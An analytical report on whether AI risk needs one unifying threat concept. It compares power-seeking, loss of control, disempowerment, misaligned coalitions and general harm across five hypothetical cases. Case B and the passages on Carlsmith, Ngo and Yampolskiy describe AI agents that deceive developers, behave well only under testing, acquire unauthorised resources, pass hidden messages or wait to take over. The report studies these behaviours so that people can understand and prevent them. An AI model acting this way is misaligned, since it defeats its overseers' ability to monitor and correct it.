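# Does AI Risk Need a Single Unifying Threat Concept?

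## The question and the terms it needs

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the ways people build and use them, will cause harm. The harms range from fraud and leaked personal data to war and human extinction, and researchers have sorted them in many ways. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected existing schemes in a database that they continue to update. By 2026 it held 1,725 categories and sub-categories of risk from 74 documents.

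Some writers suspect that a single idea, such as power-seeking by AI systems, loss of human control or human disempowerment, could show what these varied dangers have in common and where to act against them. Others think any such idea will either leave out serious dangers or become too vague to guide anyone. The disagreement is partly real, but it also arises partly because people use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

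### Risk, hazard and threat model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five technical meanings of "risk". A risk can be an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer is a risk for smokers), the cause of such an event (smoking is a health risk), the event's probability, or its expectation value, which is its probability multiplied by its severity. Decision theorists also speak of a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies the first four meanings to AI. For example, insufficient testing is a "risk" in the sense of a cause, while a 5 per cent "risk" that a language model answers wrongly is a probability.

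These meanings matter for classification because a writer who lists causes and a writer who lists events can produce different lists without disagreeing about the facts. Expectation values can also equate risks that few governments would prepare for in the same way. An accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people and an accident with a one-in-ten chance of killing 100 both have an expectation value of ten deaths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The risk from voice-cloning fraud, for instance, combines how likely people are to lose money to callers who imitate their relatives with how much they lose.

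A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a voice-cloning program is a hazard even when film studios use it to dub actors. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the capabilities of AI models as hazards because the same capability can serve medical research or a weapons programme. Removing a hazard is different from reducing its risk. Taking the cloning program off the market would remove the hazard, whereas a bank that rings customers back before making large transfers only makes fraud less likely.

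A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm would come about. In the fraud case, a caller takes a minute of a man's speech from an online video, clones his voice, rings his mother with a story about a car accident, and persuades her to send money. The term comes from cybersecurity, and Chin avoids it because it suggests an attacker, and some AI risks have none. Bengio and colleagues use "threat modelling" more broadly, to mean anticipating how a system could be exploited, misused or otherwise cause harm. The broader use suits a comparison of AI risks better, because the narrow one would exclude risks that have no attacker.

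Threat models also vary in how concrete they are. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out a very abstract one in four steps: some AI systems become capable enough to pose an existential risk, some of these develop goals that conflict with human goals, some of those seek power to achieve them, and humanity is disempowered. Every step has to hold, so if each has a probability of one half given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of one sixteenth. As Chin points out, arguments for a sudden AI takeover typically lack the physical detail that the fraud example has in plenty.

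### Category, axis, taxonomy and unifying concept

A category is a class in a list of risks, and a risk is either in it or not. Voice-cloning fraud belongs to the category that Bengio and colleagues call malicious use, which means intentionally using something to cause harm. Their other two categories are malfunctions, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and systemic risks, which arise from how AI changes organisations, society and people's behaviour.

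An axis is a question that one can ask about every risk and whose answers can be combined with the answers to other such questions. Slattery and colleagues use three: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after deployment (when a system goes into use). Voice-cloning fraud is caused by a human, is intentional, and occurs after deployment. When an employee pastes confidential files into a chatbot by mistake, the cause is also human and the timing is also after deployment, but the outcome is unintentional. Each question has "other" as a third possible answer, so there are 27 possible combinations.

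A taxonomy is a worked-out scheme of categories or axes for classifying risks. The one by Slattery and colleagues has both, with seven domains, such as misinformation or privacy and security, alongside the three questions about causes.

A unifying concept is an idea meant to cover all, or nearly all, of the threats in question. Loss of human control is a unifying concept for someone who holds that every AI danger worth worrying about is a case of it. That person must either find some loss of control in the cloned phone call or explain why the call is not a danger worth worrying about.

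A unifying threat concept can group risks in different ways. Doctors group illnesses by cause (infections), by mechanism (inflammation), by who is responsible (medical errors) and by outcome (kidney failure), and one patient may belong to all four groups. AI risks can be grouped in much the same ways. Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend, is a cause. Power-seeking is a mechanism by which a cause leads to harm. Grouping by responsible actor puts together, for example, everything that criminals do with AI, whatever the result. "Existential catastrophe" groups risks by outcome. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the term to both human extinction and a permanent dystopia, because humanity could not recover from either.

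Unity on one of these grounds does not guarantee unity on another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* divides a single class of outcome into decisive and accumulative risks. In accumulative risks, as Chin summarises the idea, lesser disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. Conversely, one writer may insist that the real problem is misalignment and another that it is disempowerment, when both accept the same threat model and are pointing to its beginning and its end.

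### What "AI risk" refers to

The phrase "AI risk" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means the amount of danger from AI, as when people say that a new model increases AI risk. Sometimes it means the whole set of dangers, including faulty medical software, deliberate attacks and mass unemployment. People who work on the safety of advanced AI have also used it much more narrowly, to mean the risk of a catastrophic accident in which a very capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly.

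The narrow use of "AI risk" is convenient and causes little confusion for someone who believes that nearly all the danger lies in such accidents, but it leads to misunderstandings with everyone else. An engineer may worry about self-driving cars and biased software in the courts but doubt that machines will ever threaten humanity, and so say she does not believe in "AI risk". She then appears to reject a whole field, although she agrees with it about every accident except the catastrophic ones. The narrow use also prejudges whether AI risk needs a unifying concept, because it covers only one kind of danger and so leaves nothing to unify.

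Some writers never make clear which meaning of "AI risk" they intend. The literature review *AI Risk* covers 81 works and excludes texts that list dangers of AI without at least briefly discussing what an AI risk is, because including them would have required guessing what the writers meant. This rule shows that such texts exist, but not how common they are.

More specific terms have the same problem. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. "Systemic risk" is even more confusing, because Bengio and colleagues use it for risk that comes from changes in society rather than directly from what AI systems can do, while the European Union's AI Act ties it to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Sources also differ on which risks they include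 under AI risk. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition leaves these to other bodies and concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

### Two questions and three positions

People who ask whether AI risk needs a single concept often conflate the narrow question of whether catastrophes from misaligned AI need one with the wide question of whether all AI risk does. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* begins with two routes to existential catastrophe, misuse and loss of control, and treats misaligned power-seeking as one class within loss of control. A theory of misaligned power-seeking could therefore be right without explaining bioterrorism or fraud.

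Arguments about one question therefore often fail to address the other. Failing to cover terrorists is not a flaw in a theory of misaligned AI if its supporters never claimed that it covered them. Likewise, the theory's success with misaligned AI is weak evidence that it extends to other risks. A yes to the wide question would formally include a yes to the narrow one, but the unifying concept might be as uninformative as "harm involving AI", which covers every case without explaining any.

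Which question a disaster falls under depends on its cause, not its size. Chin's examples of a catastrophe are several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* traces catastrophes to malicious use, races between developers, failings inside organisations and rogue AIs. Only rogue AIs clearly fall under the narrow question. A catastrophe that begins with a terrorist or a careless laboratory falls under the wide one.

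There are three positions on each question. Supporters of a single concept accept that the threats differ in detail, but hold that the threats' similarities matter more for understanding and preventing them.

Supporters of several categories or axes think the differences between risks matter most in practice. Chin, who favours axes over fixed categories, links safety measures to a risk's position on a single axis. Customer identity checks, for instance, guard against intentional harm of any sort, whether the customer wants a pathogen or a computer virus.

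According to the third position, different tasks need different concepts, and people must say what a choice between one concept and many is for before they can make it. The taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues already partly reflects this view, since one half covers the origins of risks and the other covers their effects.

How much the third position differs from the other two depends on what people want a concept to do, and they want at least five things. They may want it to explain how harm comes about, which requires a mechanism that operates in the cases the concept covers. They may also want to estimate how likely harm is, which requires counting overlapping scenarios only once. If misuse has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, loss of control also has 10 per cent, and 4 percentage points of each come from scenarios that involve both, the total is 16 per cent, not 20. Slattery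 and colleagues observed that many taxonomies allow a risk to appear in several categories for the sake of completeness. This is harmless in a checklist but causes double counting when probabilities are added.

Setting priorities depends on how likely each risk is, what anyone can do about it, and how much money or effort that would take. Assigning responsibility requires an actor to hold responsible, and a concept that groups risks by outcome does not identify one. The last job is to discover risks that people have overlooked, and a broad collection is better for this than any single list. Slattery and colleagues found risks to the welfare of AI systems in 3 per cent of frameworks and risks from several AI systems interacting in 7 per cent, so a reader who relied on one framework would probably have met neither. A concept that explains known risks well may be poor at revealing new ones,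 because the better it explains the known risks, the less reason people have to look for others.

### Five test cases

This report applies the competing approaches to the same five cases. Those who want one concept for all five have to explain what the cases share besides AI and the prospect of disaster, while those who want to separate them have to explain which differences matter and for what purpose.

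In Case A, a group wants to kill a large number of people with a disease. Its members have some training in biology but not enough to succeed alone. They ask an AI model to help them choose a pathogen, produce it and work out why their early attempts fail. The model does what they ask, and they release the pathogen.

In Case B, a company develops an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent deceives its developers about what it is doing and behaves well whenever they test it. Meanwhile, it acquires money, computing power and access to accounts that nobody meant it to have.

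In Case C, ministries, courts, banks and firms hand decisions to AI systems, one at a time, because the systems are cheaper and make fewer mistakes. Each step looks sensible, and nobody objects strongly. After some years, the people who knew how to do the work have gone, the institutions cannot run without the systems, and people can no longer take back control of the decisions.

In Case D, a small group controls AI systems that obey it completely. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a state needed soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse. The group uses the AI systems in their place and takes over the government.

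In Case E, a nuclear power keeps some of its missiles on submarines and mobile launchers so that no enemy can destroy them all in one attack. A rival begins to use AI to search satellite images and sensor data, which makes these missiles easier to find. In the next crisis, the rival has more reason to think a first strike would succeed, and the other side has more reason to fire before it loses its weapons.

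## Candidates for a single concept and the argument for having one

One can put the argument for organising AI risk under a single concept in four steps:

1. The gravest threats share a cause, a mechanism or an outcome.
2. Work on the shared element reduces all of them.
3. Attention and money are limited.
4. So the field should organise itself around that element.

The "or" in the opening step matters because a shared cause or mechanism would be more useful than a shared outcome. Threats chosen for how badly they end will share an outcome by definition, but that may give nobody anything to work on. Heart disease and road accidents both kill people, and no treatment prevents both. People could act on a shared cause or mechanism before the harm occurs, but it is much harder to find one that applies to bioterrorism, deceptive AI agents and nuclear crises. A good candidate has to cover the gravest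 threats and also identify something that people can change.

The best reason to expect a shared element is that power is useful for almost any purpose. A would-be dictator and an AI system with a badly specified goal would both benefit from money, computers and influence. Whether people can repair damage also depends on whether they keep power, since a society that still controls its institutions can usually recover from an accident. Case E is the obvious counterexample, because in it AI makes nuclear war more likely without anyone using it to take control. Supporters can reply that the survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, whereas people who have permanently lost power cannot, so Case E is not among the gravest threats. They may be right, but that depends on how likely and how bad each catastrophe would be, which a definition cannot determine.

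### Power-seeking by AI systems

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked out the most detailed candidate. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power (such as research, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
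2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with serious effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
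6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and had raised it to more than 10 per cent by May 2022.

Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain and keep power in ways that its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. This excludes unintended behavior that has other causes, such as a trading system losing money because it wrongly expects a share price to rise. It also excludes misaligned behavior that does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith describes a system that should send electricity to two towns but, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. This may do real harm, but the system does not try to take over more computers or stop engineers from replacing it, so Carlsmith does not see it as a threat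 to humanity's whole future.

The step from bad objectives to power-seeking relies on a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. According to this hypothesis, a capable system that plans in pursuit of a problematic objective will by default seek power too, because power helps with nearly any objective and the system's model of the world is accurate enough to reflect this. Carlsmith illustrates this with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders locked a ramp away before the seekers could reach it. The evidence is modest because the environment was very simple, nobody was trying to discourage the behaviour, and it is unclear how much the players planned.

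Some critics object that most people plan well without craving power. Carlsmith replies that this reflects their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Others object that human ambition is a product of evolution, which AI systems do not share. He answers that his argument relies only on the usefulness of power, not on AI systems resembling humans. But he takes seriously one version of this objection, which is that evolution was not aimed at producing creatures that avoid seeking power, whereas developers can aim for this and may not find it very hard. He also names instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

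Of the five test cases, only Case B clearly fits. The agent misleads people and acquires unauthorised resources, and both behaviours appear in Carlsmith's list of examples. In Case A the model does what the group asks and has no plans of its own. In Case C people hand over decisions without the systems seeking them, although the case would change if the systems had deliberately made people dependent. In Case D the systems obey completely, so the ambition belongs to the humans. In Case E an AI tool searches images, and the danger comes from what frightened governments do with the results.

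Carlsmith addresses only the narrow question, about misaligned AI. He calls his subject "a very specific type of worry" and sets aside the broader challenge of making AI go well. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also treat the argument from power-seeking as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. Anyone who wants misaligned power-seeking to unify AI risk would have to show that every risk it leaves out is minor or unlikely.

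### Loss of control and permanent disempowerment

Loss of control covers more, because it does not require an AI system to want anything. It means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, though writers disagree about how complete or sudden the loss must be. The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) groups loss of control with catastrophic misalignment in one family of scenarios, in which AI disempowers humans or causes them mass harm. This defines the family by its outcome rather than by whether anyone could have stopped the system. The essay lists misuse and the concentration of power among a few humans as separate families, though it allows that all of them overlap. Anyone who wants loss of control to cover all these dangers therefore has to stretch the concept.

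Loss of control is hard to apply as a concept because it is unclear whose control matters. In Case D the small group fully controls its systems, while everyone else has lost control of both the systems and the government. This is not a loss of control if control by anybody is enough, but it clearly is one if the public must have control. Requiring public control would also make every dictatorship that uses computers an example. Case A raises the same problem, since the group directs the model successfully but the developer, who presumably did not want it used for a massacre, does not. Case B fits if the developers can no longer correct or stop the agent, and it comes close even before then, because they cannot correct behaviour they do not know about. Case C clearly fits. Case E does not, because the commanders can switch off the image-searching system at any time, though they may lose control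 of the crisis.

The concept of permanent human disempowerment instead groups threats by outcome. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* separates the claim that misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent disempowerment from the claim that permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. Someone could accept the second claim and still think humans are more likely to lose power in another way, such as the slow handover in Case C, which writers call gradual disempowerment. The concept can therefore cover several mechanisms, which is its main attraction.

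But "human" is as ambiguous here as "control" was. Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns nearly all of humanity, and he adds that he does not assume humans should always keep power. He wants to avoid a loss that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, so Case D does not count on his reading, because humans impose the loss. If it does not matter who imposes the loss, Case D counts for everyone except the group in charge, provided that nobody can ever remove that group. Case C counts if the handover is widespread and lasting. Case B shows only how disempowerment might begin. Cases A and E would count if so many people died that civilisation never recovered, but "disempowerment" would be an odd name for this, since the victims' main loss was their lives.

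Grouping by outcome also gives little practical guidance. A government that wants to prevent permanent disempowerment still has to decide whether to inspect AI agents for deception, keep human staff in its ministries, or limit what any one group can do with obedient AI systems. Each measure addresses a different cause. The concept can help the government decide which catastrophes to prioritize, but not what to do about them.

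### Misaligned coalitions

*Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a talk that grew out of research at OpenAI, is the most ambitious attempt to find a shared mechanism. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Nearly everyone who classifies AI risks separates misuse by humans from misalignment in AI systems, and Ngo proposes dropping this division. He calls the talk a provocation, and its brevity leaves some gaps in the argument.

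Ngo starts from the shift in AI systems from tools to agents. A person who misuses a tool has to carry out the harmful plan, whereas misusing an agent means telling it to carry out the plan itself. If an AI agent were emptying a bank's accounts, the bank would see much the same activity whether a criminal had given the order or the agent had formed the goal in training. The two cases differ only in how they begin, and Ngo doubts that this should be the main basis for classifying threats.

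In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) had already found the division unhelpful. Grace's example is a businessman called Bob, who can buy an AI system that will make his firm thrive. He suspects that if everyone buys such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. This result fits the AI systems' goals but not humanity's, which makes it misalignment. Bob knowingly chose it, which looks like misuse. It may also have been an accident on the part of the legislators who left the choice to him. Grace argues that outcomes result from several parties' choices together, so often no single party's values explain them.

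Ngo argues that the division fails in technical work too, because people who try hard to prevent misuse end up solving many of the same problems as people who try to prevent misalignment. He pairs the problems as follows:

- Monitoring what AI systems do resembles monitoring what users do with them, and much of the infrastructure would be the same.
- Detecting deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it switches to a different policy, resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in the system. In both cases some set of inputs radically changes the behaviour.
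- Stopping AI systems from passing each other hidden messages (steganography) resembles stopping jailbreaks, in which a user writes an input that gets a system to ignore its safeguards. In both cases one party gives an AI system an input that leads it to do something bad.
- Rogue AI resembles the concentration of power in human hands.

The last pair belongs to governance, where Ngo thinks the standard categories are too coarse. Misuse covers different actors, and a policy that makes sense against one may be a mistake against another. People usually picture terrorists building a bioweapon with an AI model that anybody can download, so the natural response is to restrict such models. But Ngo points out that states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons. States will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so restricting open models would not stop them and might deprive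 everyone else of tools for defence. Misalignment also covers different problems, since a misaligned system might run on a single server in the Bahamas, in a product that a company has deployed to a million people, or throughout a major military.

He proposes replacing the two categories with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that attempts to grab power illegitimately. His examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He says engineers and governments usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge, which may be impossible to tell.

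Ngo admits that he has no clear classification of these coalitions, only a range from small actors to large ones. People who fear small actors worry about AI being decentralised, while those who fear large actors worry about it being centralised. He suspects that American Democrats tend to worry more about decentralisation and Republicans more about centralisation, and he wants a frame that covers both worries so that AI safety does not split into two camps.

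The concept fits Case D very well, since a small group and its obedient machines seize a state. It also fits Case B if an agent with no human partners counts as a coalition. Case A fits less easily than Ngo's mention of terrorist groups suggests, because the group wants to kill people and has no evident plan to rule anyone. It meets the definition only if the power to kill counts as the power it is grabbing. Nobody grabs power in Case C, where every step is lawful and most people welcome it, or in Case E, where governments prepare for war with weapons they already command. Grace's story about Bob, the best-known example of the old categories failing, does not clearly fit the new concept either, because he makes a legal purchase for his own firm.

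"Illegitimate" is also a difficult word. If the group in Case D first gets a frightened parliament to pass an emergency law, some citizens will call the takeover legitimate and others will call it a coup. Engineers building the concept into a monitoring system would need to know in advance whether such a takeover counts as illegitimate.

### Whether parallel problems have one remedy

Ngo's pairs are the best available support for the claim that work on a shared element reduces all the threats. They show that some tools have more than one use. They would show that one remedy serves both problems only if the same measure worked about equally well on each, and the pairs vary a good deal in how nearly they meet that standard.

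Monitoring comes closest. A company can use the same logs, alarms and reviewers to watch its customers and its agents. In Case A the warning signs are in the requests, because the group keeps asking about pathogens. In Case B the developers' requests are innocent, and the signs are in what the agent does afterwards. Unlike most customers, the agent may also know how the monitoring works and have access to the computers that run it. A company could share most of the equipment and still need different tests and protections for customers and agents.

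Whether one defence works against both planted and unplanted hidden triggers depends on the method. A tool that could read a system's internal workings and reveal a concealed policy would help whether an attacker planted the policy or it arose in training. Checking the training data for signs of tampering helps only if there was an attacker. Defences against hidden messages and jailbreaks overlap less. The defence against a jailbreak is to make the receiving system refuse, but this achieves nothing if that system is cooperating with the sender. Rewording every message between two AI systems might destroy a hidden code but could leave a jailbreak in plain English intact.

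The comparison between rogue AI and concentrated power fails because a remedy for one can make the other worse. Suppose researchers learn to build AI systems that always try to do what their operators want. This would prevent Case B but give the group in Case D the machines it needs. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* argues that AGI systems that always try to obey their operators would concentrate power in those operators' hands, and that the operators would almost certainly exploit it catastrophically in time. Similarly, under Carlsmith's definition of alignment, a system that faithfully pursues its builder's disastrous aim counts as fully aligned with the builder.

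Someone who wants a single remedy can respond by choosing a better one. Developers might train systems to accept correction from legitimate overseers and to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. This would help in both Case B and Case D, which is a point in favour of Ngo's concept over misalignment alone. But developers would have to decide who is legitimate, and the group in Case D might train its own systems without the refusal. The training also would not help in Case C or E, where nobody gives the systems an order they ought to refuse.

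The three standard kinds of danger also differ in how much people already know about handling them. *Alignment is not all you need* presents the view that malfunctions will largely disappear as systems become more competent, existing measures against bioterrorism and cyberattack can deal with most misuse, and nobody is sure how to solve misalignment. On that view, another year's work is worth different amounts in the three areas, even if they share some tools. Alignment might still reduce misuse, on the same view, if the most capable models have safeguards against harmful requests and users cannot remove them. Work on one danger can help with another in this way, but whether it does depends on the details of the remedy.

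Ngo's bioweapons example creates another problem for his own proposal. He objects to "misuse" because it groups terrorists with states, which require opposite policies, but "misaligned coalition" groups them too. He could answer that the actor's size matters and whether a human or an AI system is in charge does not, but then he has mostly exchanged one distinction for another. The distinction he gives up is still useful, because police can deter a human conspirator with the threat of prison, and a court assigning blame needs to know who gave the order.

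### "Harm from AI" and the price of breadth

A supporter of one concept could avoid these gaps by choosing a wider one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the widest candidate that still has some content. They define AI safety research as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems, a view they call the Safety Conception. Research on biased software and leaked personal data therefore belongs to the field as fully as research on bioterrorism or power-seeking machines.

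Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that researchers often work with a concept narrower than this definition. Many treat AI safety as chiefly about catastrophes from future systems, and some treat it as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies and reduces hazards in things like aircraft and power stations. The definition also excludes research that is not mainly about reducing harm, such as projects that ask when an algorithm can legitimately exercise power over citizens, seek justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, or look for new forms of political representation.

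Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception partly by pointing to what it explains. Much technical work, such as research on how models process information internally, applies to both current and future systems and has no special connection with catastrophe. Small and large harms can also have the same source. They observe that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that their training text contained both. A definition limited to catastrophes would hide this shared source.

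"Harm from AI" covers all five cases, though two are less obvious. In Case E, the AI tool helps cause a war that people then choose to fight, so the harm reaches its victims through human decisions. In Case C, the systems make fewer mistakes than the officials they replaced, and many citizens may get better service, so anyone who calls it a threat has to regard the loss of self-government as a harm in itself.

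In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, the political scientist Sartori (1970) explained the drawback of such wide coverage. His colleagues had begun to compare political systems all over the world, as the number of states rose from about 80 in 1946 towards 150. They made their Western vocabulary fit the new cases by letting the words become vaguer, which Sartori called conceptual stretching. He concluded that scholars seemed able to cover more cases only by saying less about them, and less precisely.

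Sartori explained the problem with two terms from logic. The extension of a word is the set of things to which it applies, and its intension is the set of properties that something must have for the word to apply. A researcher can legitimately widen the extension by removing a property and keeping the others exact, which Sartori called climbing a ladder of abstraction. "Civil service" applies only where there is a modern state, "administration" applies more widely, and "staff" applies to almost any political order. Each term conveys less than the one before, but a researcher can still check whether it fits. Stretching a concept also widens its extension, but by blurring the properties.

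The candidates for a single AI threat form a rough ladder from specific to general. Carlsmith's concept requires an AI system that seeks power, against its designers' intentions, because of a flaw in its objectives. Dropping the requirements about who seeks power and where that ambition came from, and adding that the attempt must be illegitimate, gives something close to Ngo's coalition. Removing the attempt leaves disempowerment, which can happen even if nobody seeks it. If the loss need not be a loss of power, the concept becomes harm. Each of these steps changes the definition openly. By contrast, a writer who applies "loss of control" to Case B, where developers lose control of an agent, and then to Case D, where citizens lose control of their government, is stretching the term, because the word stays the same while its meaning changes.

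Sartori proposed that a concept is too broad to be useful in research if no one can say what it is not. His example was the "group" in a school of political theory that explained all politics by the activity of groups. The theorists never said what would count as a non-group, so no observation could show that the concept failed to apply. Their colleagues did a lot of good research, but they relied on an everyday sense of particular groups and drew little from the theory.

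Harm from AI passes Sartori's test as a boundary for a research field, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini can name projects that lie outside it. It fails as a way to understand threats, because every threat from AI involves harm. Ngo's concept does better on this test, since many things are not illegitimate attempts to seize power. But it lacks what Sartori called the medium level, where one divides a general class into types by stating exactly how they differ. Until someone supplies that classification, practical work on coalitions will have to rely on familiar ideas such as "terrorist group" and "state bioweapons programme", much as research on politics relied on familiar ideas of particular groups.

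### Limited attention and the shape of the field

The claim that attention and money are limited is the easiest part of the argument to accept. Leicht writes in *The flood* that only a handful of advocacy organisations do AI safety policy work in Washington. He was writing about a large influx of money, so funds may no longer be scarce. But only a few of those organisations can use the new money, so the shortage has moved from money to people and institutions.

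Leicht's conclusion, however, is nearly the opposite of what supporters of a single concept need. He warns that money that flows too narrowly and visibly will raise suspicion and provoke opponents, and he wants it to reach a wide field with contacts across the political spectrum. Limited capacity is a reason to choose carefully, but it only justifies concentrating on one thing if concentration works, and in politics it may not.

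Harding and Kirk-Giannini object more generally to organising the field around anything narrower than harm. They imagine three versions of the research community. The first ranks projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third counts all harm but accepts only engineering methods. They argue that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two automatically discard good projects. They add that a focus on catastrophe favours researchers who already believe in it. If two teams ran similar experiments on a current model, only the team that described its work as preparation for future systems would count as doing safety research.

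The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the unrestricted community ranks projects by the harm they will prevent, so we should expect it to prevent the most. Real funders have to guess how much harm a project will prevent, and a foundation with six staff and a thousand applications may do better with a rough rule such as "put power-seeking first" than with an instruction to weigh every possible harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved it, but they suspect it does not. Whether it does depends on how much harm each kind of work prevents, which cannot be settled by their definition of the field.

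They still accept that the field should have one organising idea, but they dispute how narrow it should be. They want research on social harms and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Their idea unites the researchers but does not set priorities. Carlsmith's concept could, but an organisation that followed it alone would have no reason to employ anyone to work on Case C or E.

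Even if the threats share an element, work on it helps with all of them, and resources are short, it does not follow that the whole field should be organized around that element. A hospital can run one laboratory for all its wards without merging the wards. Similarly, AI companies could share monitoring tools between the team that investigates customers and the team that investigates agents, while keeping the two teams separate. How much to spend on each shared tool depends on its costs and benefits. The four steps therefore support looking for shared remedies more strongly than they support a single concept.

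The following table applies each candidate to the five cases.

| Candidate | Case A: pathogen attack | Case B: deceptive agent | Case C: decisions handed over | Case D: takeover with obedient AI | Case E: nuclear crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | No: the model has no plans of its own | Yes | No: the systems do not seek the power they get | No: the systems obey | No |
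| Loss of control | Only if it includes a developer's control over users | Yes, once the developers cannot correct or stop the agent | Yes | Only if it means the public's control | No: commanders can still switch the system off |
| Permanent human disempowerment | Only if civilisation never recovers | Not yet, but it could end this way | Yes, if widespread and lasting | For everyone outside the group, if nobody can remove it | Only if civilisation never recovers |
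| Misaligned coalition | Only if the power to kill counts | Yes, if an agent alone can be a coalition | No: every step is lawful | Yes | No |
| Harm from AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing self-government is a harm in itself | Yes | Yes, through human decisions |

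## Classifying AI risks along several axes

It is unclear whether Case D counts as "loss of control", because the small group keeps control of the AI systems while everyone else loses it. One way around this is to replace the single verdict with separate answers to narrower questions, such as who caused the harm, whether anyone intended it and when it arose. Each question is an axis along which risks can be classified.

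To classify risks along several axes, researchers choose a set of questions and fix the possible answers to each. They then code the risks, giving each risk one answer per question, and look at the combinations that result. The number of possible combinations is the product of the numbers of answers. Three questions with two answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and adding "other" as a third answer to each question gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

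Classifying risks along several axes at once can reveal risks that a list would leave out. Suppose a researcher classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, and by whether the harm is intentional. She will easily find examples of humans causing harm on purpose and AI systems causing it by accident. The two axes also produce a category for AI systems that cause harm on purpose, and if she has no examples of it, she has to decide whether such harm is impossible or whether nobody has looked for it. This only works if the axes are reasonably independent. If every human-caused risk were intentional and every AI-caused risk unintentional, the second axis would add nothing to the first.

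### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classifies dangerous AI systems by whether they become dangerous before or after deployment and by what makes them dangerous. Three of his four causes are external to the system: someone makes it dangerous on purpose, someone makes a mistake, or something in the environment interferes. The fourth is internal, which he defines as changes the system makes to itself. The two stages and four causes give eight pathways, and he offers examples of each.

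| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An insider sabotages the software | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | People obtain a complete AI system from a signal from space | A system that improves itself starts to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | A hacker reverses the objective of a system for curing cancer, so that it tries to cause more | A user gives a disastrous order without thinking it through | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly | A system that has behaved well for years tries to take over |

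A signal from space gets as much room in this grid as an ordinary design error. The grid helps find possibilities, but it doesn't show which of them deserve attention. Yampolskiy argues separately that deliberate design is the most dangerous cause, because someone who builds a harmful system on purpose can include every other kind of unsafe component.

He also acknowledges that a system can acquire dangerous properties at both stages and that most of the problems he describes could fit several pathways, so he puts each one where he thinks it is most likely to occur. For systems that improve themselves, he calls the line between the stages "very blurry" and suggests asking instead whether the system has already surpassed human intelligence. Timing therefore means something different in the last column than in the other three.

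Case B has this difficulty. Yampolskiy classifies a system that passes every test while waiting to take over as independent and post-deployment. But if the agent in Case B deceives people because its developers trained it badly, the danger arose by mistake and before deployment. The two classifications differ because the first is based on when the agent started to act on its goals and the second on where those goals came from.

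### The MIT AI Risk Repository

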